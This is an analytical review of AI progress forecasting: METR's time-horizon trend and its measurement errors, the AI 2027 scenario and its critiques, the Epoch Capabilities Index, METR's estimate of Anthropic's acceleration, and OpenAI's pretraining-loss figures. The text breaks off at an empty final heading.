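The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by leaving out groups of tasks and predicting the results on them. Its average error was lower than the standard method's on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

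This could have undermined the faster trend, because the best models of 2023 and 2024 were crossing the flat stretch. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in METR's revised estimates. But growth stayed fast after models left that stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. That calculation uses only two models, each with a wide interval, but the result is close to the 3.6 months that METR found a year later.

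Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also found that METR's horizons follow their estimates of ability, α, almost perfectly once both are on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much models have improved, even where the hours are inaccurate. Forecasts are less reliable, because nobody knows the shape of f beyond about a day. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 40 and 400 hours, horizons could grow rapidly with little improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep improving.

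### Errors in the human times

Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors tend to raise the measured horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest include many whose length METR overestimated by chance. One correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

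Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, makes horizons shorter. METR averages only the successful times, so if someone works on a task for ten hours and gives up, those hours don't raise the task's estimated length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that counting such failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

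The doubling time is so stable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and those ratios stay the same. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the date of a milestone by only 3.3 doublings, about a year at the latest pace.

The argument fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose METR's estimates of task length are right for tasks of about an hour but twice too long for those of several hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon would stay at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5's would drop from 320 to 160. The horizon would then have doubled 1.4 times in the nine months between them, instead of 2.4 times. The doubling time would be 6.4 months instead of 3.7, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

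ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which is one possible source of such an error. In a January 2026 article for METR (2026), Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Since most of the long tasks have no human times, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR would have to pay people to do more of the long tasks to fix this, because better statistics cannot. Each attempt would take days of skilled work.

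### Other tasks and longer horizons

The definition of the horizon affects its growth rate too. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested, instead of using a 50% success rate. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

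The gap arises because the new measure is the task length at which two falling lines cross, one for the model and one for people. If the log-odds of success fall with the logarithm of task length at a slope of 0.6 for a model and 0.4 for people, the crossing point moves 0.6/(0.6 − 0.4) = 3 times as fast as the model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale. The forecast based on this measure was that models would match people at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which fits the forecast so far.

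Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen. At a seven-month doubling time, that gap amounts to a delay of three to four years. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The resulting order of the models was sensible, but the horizons depended on the choice of human times and the kind of problem. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore no guide to a model's horizon in another field.

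Horizons of months are also hard to forecast. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, but several people can't usefully split the debugging of one small fault. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and its measured horizon could rise very quickly. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Forecasts that assume ever shorter doubling times, such as AI 2027, depend on the trend at these lengths, where METR has not yet measured it.

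## AI 2027: a forecast built on an accelerating trend

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. In it, a fictional American company automates its programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at almost all mental work, by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author, worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of his co-authors. The scenario's dates depend on METR's time-horizon trend and on the assumption that its doubling time will keep shrinking.

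### Where the dates came from

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. Their simpler method extends METR's trend, using the 80% time horizon instead of the 50% one. These were their central inputs:

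| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years | 1.5 months |
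| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 5.5 times |

Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought an AI able to do real six-month tasks could probably automate coding. He raised the threshold to 10 years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were new to the code. His 80% interval for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years.

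Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration for two main reasons. First, METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, half the long-run figure, though from few data points. Second, Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

The forecast also accounts separately for AI speeding up AI research. In the simulation, algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast as in 2024 at the start, and 5.5 or 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model, and AI doesn't speed up the other half, which comes from computing power. With Lifland's 8.5, overall progress is (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast. The speedup applied to every run, so horizons grew faster than exponentially even in the runs labelled "exponential".

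This method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. A second method started from the date when AI would nearly reach the maximum score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, and added months for each way real work is harder. It gave Lifland 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch on 2033.

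### The mathematics of shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less, so the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total time for n doublings approaches 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Equivalently, the doubling time falls by 0.1 months every month and reaches zero after 40 months. In general, if the first doubling takes time T and each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fraction a, the horizon becomes infinite after T/a.

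| Each doubling is shorter by | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40 months | 80 months | never |
| 5% | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 21 months | 26 months | 27 months |

On such a curve, the threshold chosen for a superhuman coder has little effect on the forecast date. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is 9.9 doublings above 15 minutes, and Lifland's of 10 years is 16.3. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, AI would reach these thresholds after 45 and 73 months, a gap of more than two years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach them after 29 and 37 months, so the 80-fold difference between the thresholds would move the date by only eight months.

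The date of the infinite horizon depends heavily on the first doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, every month of error in the first doubling time moves that date by ten months. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the infinite horizon anywhere from April 2027 to September 2032. The 10% figure matters just as much, but the April 2025 model included no uncertainty in it.

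### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, objects first to the form of the curve. After the date when the horizon reaches infinity, the formula gives complex numbers, so it has no meaningful answer for the horizon in 2030. That date also doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. Because the curve's doubling times shrink, they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months.

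Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project argued in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon requires a longer first doubling time. By that rule, a model with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a doubling time of about 16 years. This answers the objection in principle, but it also means that a forecaster can't take the doubling time from one period and the horizon from another.

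titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. With the central inputs, the accelerating curve did not match METR's data at all. The formula for AI's effect on research gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing research down. The authors accepted this one as a bug, and fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. The corrected accelerating curve fits the past much better, which the authors' reply puts down to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing. The corrected exponential fits worse.

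Even a good fit to past data would have proved little. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also found that in the second method, the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

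The authors still defended acceleration, mainly by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential, but the argument doesn't show when. Lifland admits that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before that AI arrives, though he thinks this less likely. His intuition, from his experience of coding, is that substantial acceleration begins at horizons of weeks to months.

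### The December 2025 model

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly to allow for diminishing returns in software research. That moved his median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. With all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median became November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

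In December the group replaced the model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would help less with research before that point. Each doubling of the horizon still took less than the last, but the new model measured this in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months. Each doubling now needed 8% less effective compute than the one before. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, Lifland's estimate at the time, the horizon becomes infinite after 5.5/0.08 = 69 months, compared with 45 months using the April values.

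### The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026

The scenario made many dated predictions, which its authors have graded several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expressed each result as a pace relative to the scenario's. Averaged over categories, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But 85% may have been out of reach because of the faulty questions that OpenAI later found, so this miss is weak evidence of slow progress in programming.

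The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace in the scenario's chart. titotal had pointed out that no version of the model had produced that chart, and that its caption said each doubling would take 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%. Lifland agreed that the chart didn't represent the model.

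OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as the scenario had predicted. The scenario also described mid-2025 fairly accurately, with AI agents that could book things online but struggled to attract users, and more specialised coding agents that were beginning to change programmers' work.

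By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The average no longer included some older predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from the choice of measures. The update also found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a priority, both of which happen by mid-2026 in the scenario, and recorded this as a clear miss.

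### Successive median dates

In 2025, the forecast dates for the larger milestones moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier. The milestones also changed. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, a slightly less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" is more demanding because it can also replace the human researchers.

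| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

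In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. Its update gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method doesn't require a time horizon for an automated coder, but its result is very sensitive to the starting uplift. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible starting value, and the same calculation from there gives 2030.

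Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their biggest reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario on this one measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This model seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress, after the original overestimated it for the early years.

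### The path so far and the end point

The record supports the scenario's short-run path fairly well, allowing for a somewhat slower pace. It is much weaker evidence for the end point, because a steady trend and an accelerating one can fit the same data for a long time. With the April 2025 inputs and no extra help from AI research, the curve with shrinking doubling times gives 5.6 doublings in the 20 months to November 2026, or one every 3.6 months on average. METR reported that same doubling time that month, but a constant 3.6 months would produce the same growth. Over the next year, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours at the constant rate, but to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, if doubling times kept shrinking.

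Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the acceleration has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). Even if he is right, that doesn't show that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence, the scenario's last step. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a slow last step usually think that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and faster work inside an AI company is no evidence against that. The AI 2027 scorecards can't test the last step either, because every prediction graded so far comes before the point in the scenario where AI takes over the coding.

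## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many tests into one trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. A single test rarely lasts long enough to show a change of pace, so the ECI joins tests of different difficulty into one long series. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relies partly on a version of the ECI. In November 2026, AI 2027 brought its dates forward, partly because of that estimate.

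### How the index joins tests

Anson Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. Each model m has a capability C, and each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is a logistic function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. On a test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, raising a model's capability from 2 to 4 lifts its score only from 88% to 98%. On a harder test, with the same slope and a difficulty of 3, the same improvement lifts the score from 27% to 73%, which makes it much easier to see.

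Models that took several tests link those tests together. In this example, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Model B scores 95% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 3. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test also has a difficulty of 3, and C's 73% on it puts C's capability at 4. A and C are 3 units apart, even though they have no test in common.

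In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and one shared model isn't enough to determine both a test's slope and its difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four tests. That left 179 models, 38 tests and 1,324 scores, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. The fit uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so the roughly straight-line rise in the best models' capabilities over time isn't built into the method.

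Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public ECI uses different units, in which Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 25 ECI points.

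### What one number leaves out

Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 160 is not twice as capable as one with an ECI of 80. Differences between scores are easier to interpret, but they still depend on the assumed S-curve. A forecaster who assumed a different curve could get different differences between the same models, and a linear trend might no longer be linear.

The index also treats capability as a single quantity, but models from different companies have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicts, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. The method still predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on tests with more than 40 scores.

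The tests themselves cause several other problems. Mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented, and errors in the answer keys or contamination affect the index just as they affect a single test. Splitting one test into two similar halves and entering both would count its results twice. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The index also leaves out price and speed.

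To give the scale some meaning, the paper relates it to METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. Across the models with both measures, the fit was good (R² = 0.85), better than for most single tests. The formula is less reliable outside the range of the original data. The best ECI score of November 2026, 174, translates to a horizon of roughly 100 hours, while METR reported at most 27 hours for public models that month. METR had made its tasks harder by then, which may explain part of the gap.

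### The forecast for 2028 and the trend so far

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. They called this a naive forecast because it ignores the causes of the trend. It could be too high if growth in computing power slows, or too low if AI speeds up AI research.

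In ECI points, the forecast is a gain of about 14 a year, reaching roughly 194 in October 2028. Epoch AI's September 2026 update also put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The paper's forecast for that date is about 167, so the record was about half a year ahead. However, the conversion between the two scales is rough, and Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive.

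How far the record is above the trend depends on the yearly rate used. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the best models. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 171 for November 2026, and 14 points a year gives about 168. One new record a few points above either line is not enough to establish a trend break, meaning a change in slope or a jump in level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. This makes a fluke less likely, but the two results are so close in time that they effectively count as one date in the trend.

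### Compute and algorithms as causes

The index also offers a way to separate two causes of the trend. Ho and colleagues assume that capability depends on training compute F, the number of operations used to train a model, and on the quality b of its algorithms and data:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the differences between them show the effect of extra compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

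On these figures, better algorithms and data produced a little over half of the annual gain of 0.55 units, and the rest corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. But each family has only four models, and the estimated efficiency gain is 5-fold and 4-fold a year for the first two families but 20-fold for Llama 3.1. The full uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold, so the sixfold estimate is weak support for any forecast that depends on it.

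There may be no single yearly rate of efficiency gain, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10% of the computation at 10²⁰ operations and gives a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. Measurements on small models are consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per run. Better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Scale may explain part of the gap between 1.9 and 6, but the studies also used different tests.

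Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had access to figures that outside researchers have to estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records, and public estimates had typically been too high. If an estimate is twice the true figure, the formula attributes to compute 0.12 units that came from algorithms, or about five months of algorithmic progress at the paper's rate. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. A chip shortage could therefore slow the trend even if the final training runs stayed small.

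### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated data in which the pace of progress doubled at a known date, fitted two joined straight lines, and compared the slopes before and after the join. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the usual level to four times that level.

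The method also raises many false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a real doubling of pace and the method caught them all, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. The paper recommends using the method as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

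When applied to the real index, the method detected a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. That is just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for an acceleration, but other evidence supports an acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared several curves by fitting them to older data and predicting newer results. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best described the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

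The estimated break comes before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so the date doesn't fit the usual explanation that reasoning models caused it. The fitting method may account for this. Two joined lines can't represent a jump, so if the data contain one, the fitted line has to turn upwards before it to reach the new level. Epoch AI's separate lines allow for a jump.

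A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code on machine-learning tasks, without outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on such conditions. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. If there really was none, the acceleration on the other measures came partly from what developers trained their models to do.

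According to Ho and colleagues, a straight-line forecast fitted to data up to September 2024, just before the change, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

In the second half of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Using AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as since March 2024. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the ratio fell to 1.4.

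METR judged that Anthropic's pace on clearly specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, while other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. The report also notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

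The AECI is also harder to interpret than the public index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, describes the AECI as a version of the index built on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

As with the 2024 break, the data may contain a jump as well as a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched it well. This difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises the score once, while a steeper slope keeps raising it. METR rejected the idea of a jump with no change in slope.

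The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. On the public ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. The industry's best score followed OpenAI while OpenAI was ahead and Anthropic once Anthropic had caught up, so the two speed-ups did not make the trend for the best models four times as steep. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

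This reading explains why the ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, because the switch from one company's line to another's would raise the combined slope by less than either company's own speed-up. METR has its own explanations for the drop, including that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models. The evidence from test scores doesn't favour METR's account of the cause over nostalgebraist's. METR also had interviews and internal records, but most of those are not public.

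Later results could help show why Anthropic's scores began rising faster. If the cause was a single gain from reinforcement learning, the scores should keep rising along the new line. If the main cause is AI research assistants and they keep getting better, the line should bend upwards again. Treating METR's ratio of 1.9 as a lasting slope assumes no further acceleration, whereas AI 2027's curve requires it.

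### Pretraining loss, a measure without questions

Companies also track progress with a measure that needs no test questions. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token, and its pretraining loss is its average error on text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln(pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Another name for the loss is log-perplexity, and lower is better.

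Developers can predict the loss of a large model from much smaller ones. For a fixed training recipe, it tends to follow a power law,

L(F) = E + A × F^(−γ),

where F is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and γ are constants. Suppose E is 0.5 and three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, have losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The part above 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time, so two further steps should give 0.76 and 0.70. Such forecasts can be precise because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and each one registers even a slight improvement in the prediction.

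Tests usually give credit only for a fully correct answer, which hides slight improvements. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 98% it solves 67%. Models from small training runs would all score near zero, so a forecaster would have no trend to extend. The score also depends on what the developer does after pretraining, and on whether the model may write out its reasoning or use tools.

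Therefore, even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The power law also holds only while the recipe stays the same. It relates loss to compute, not to dates, and a better recipe shifts the whole curve.

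### OpenAI's loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI had tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

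Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two joined lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

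The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was shallow. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, roughly as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled, so the ratio compares a period of fast progress with one of very little.

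gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this accounts for most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the accumulated research and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, the fast fall is a period of catching up, and extending it for years would be a mistake.

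The measurement may also have changed, because OpenAI's newer models split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early slope look too flat. It would not explain a fall that began two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. One criticism is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test set of code. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and other material. The three sets of results agreed closely, which makes the criticism less convincing, though OpenAI's own models might differ.

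Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. He also thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that he expects AI to contribute to those advances. The loss will be easy to check, but there is no clear standard for which abilities would count as "transformative."

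### Why loss and the index disagree

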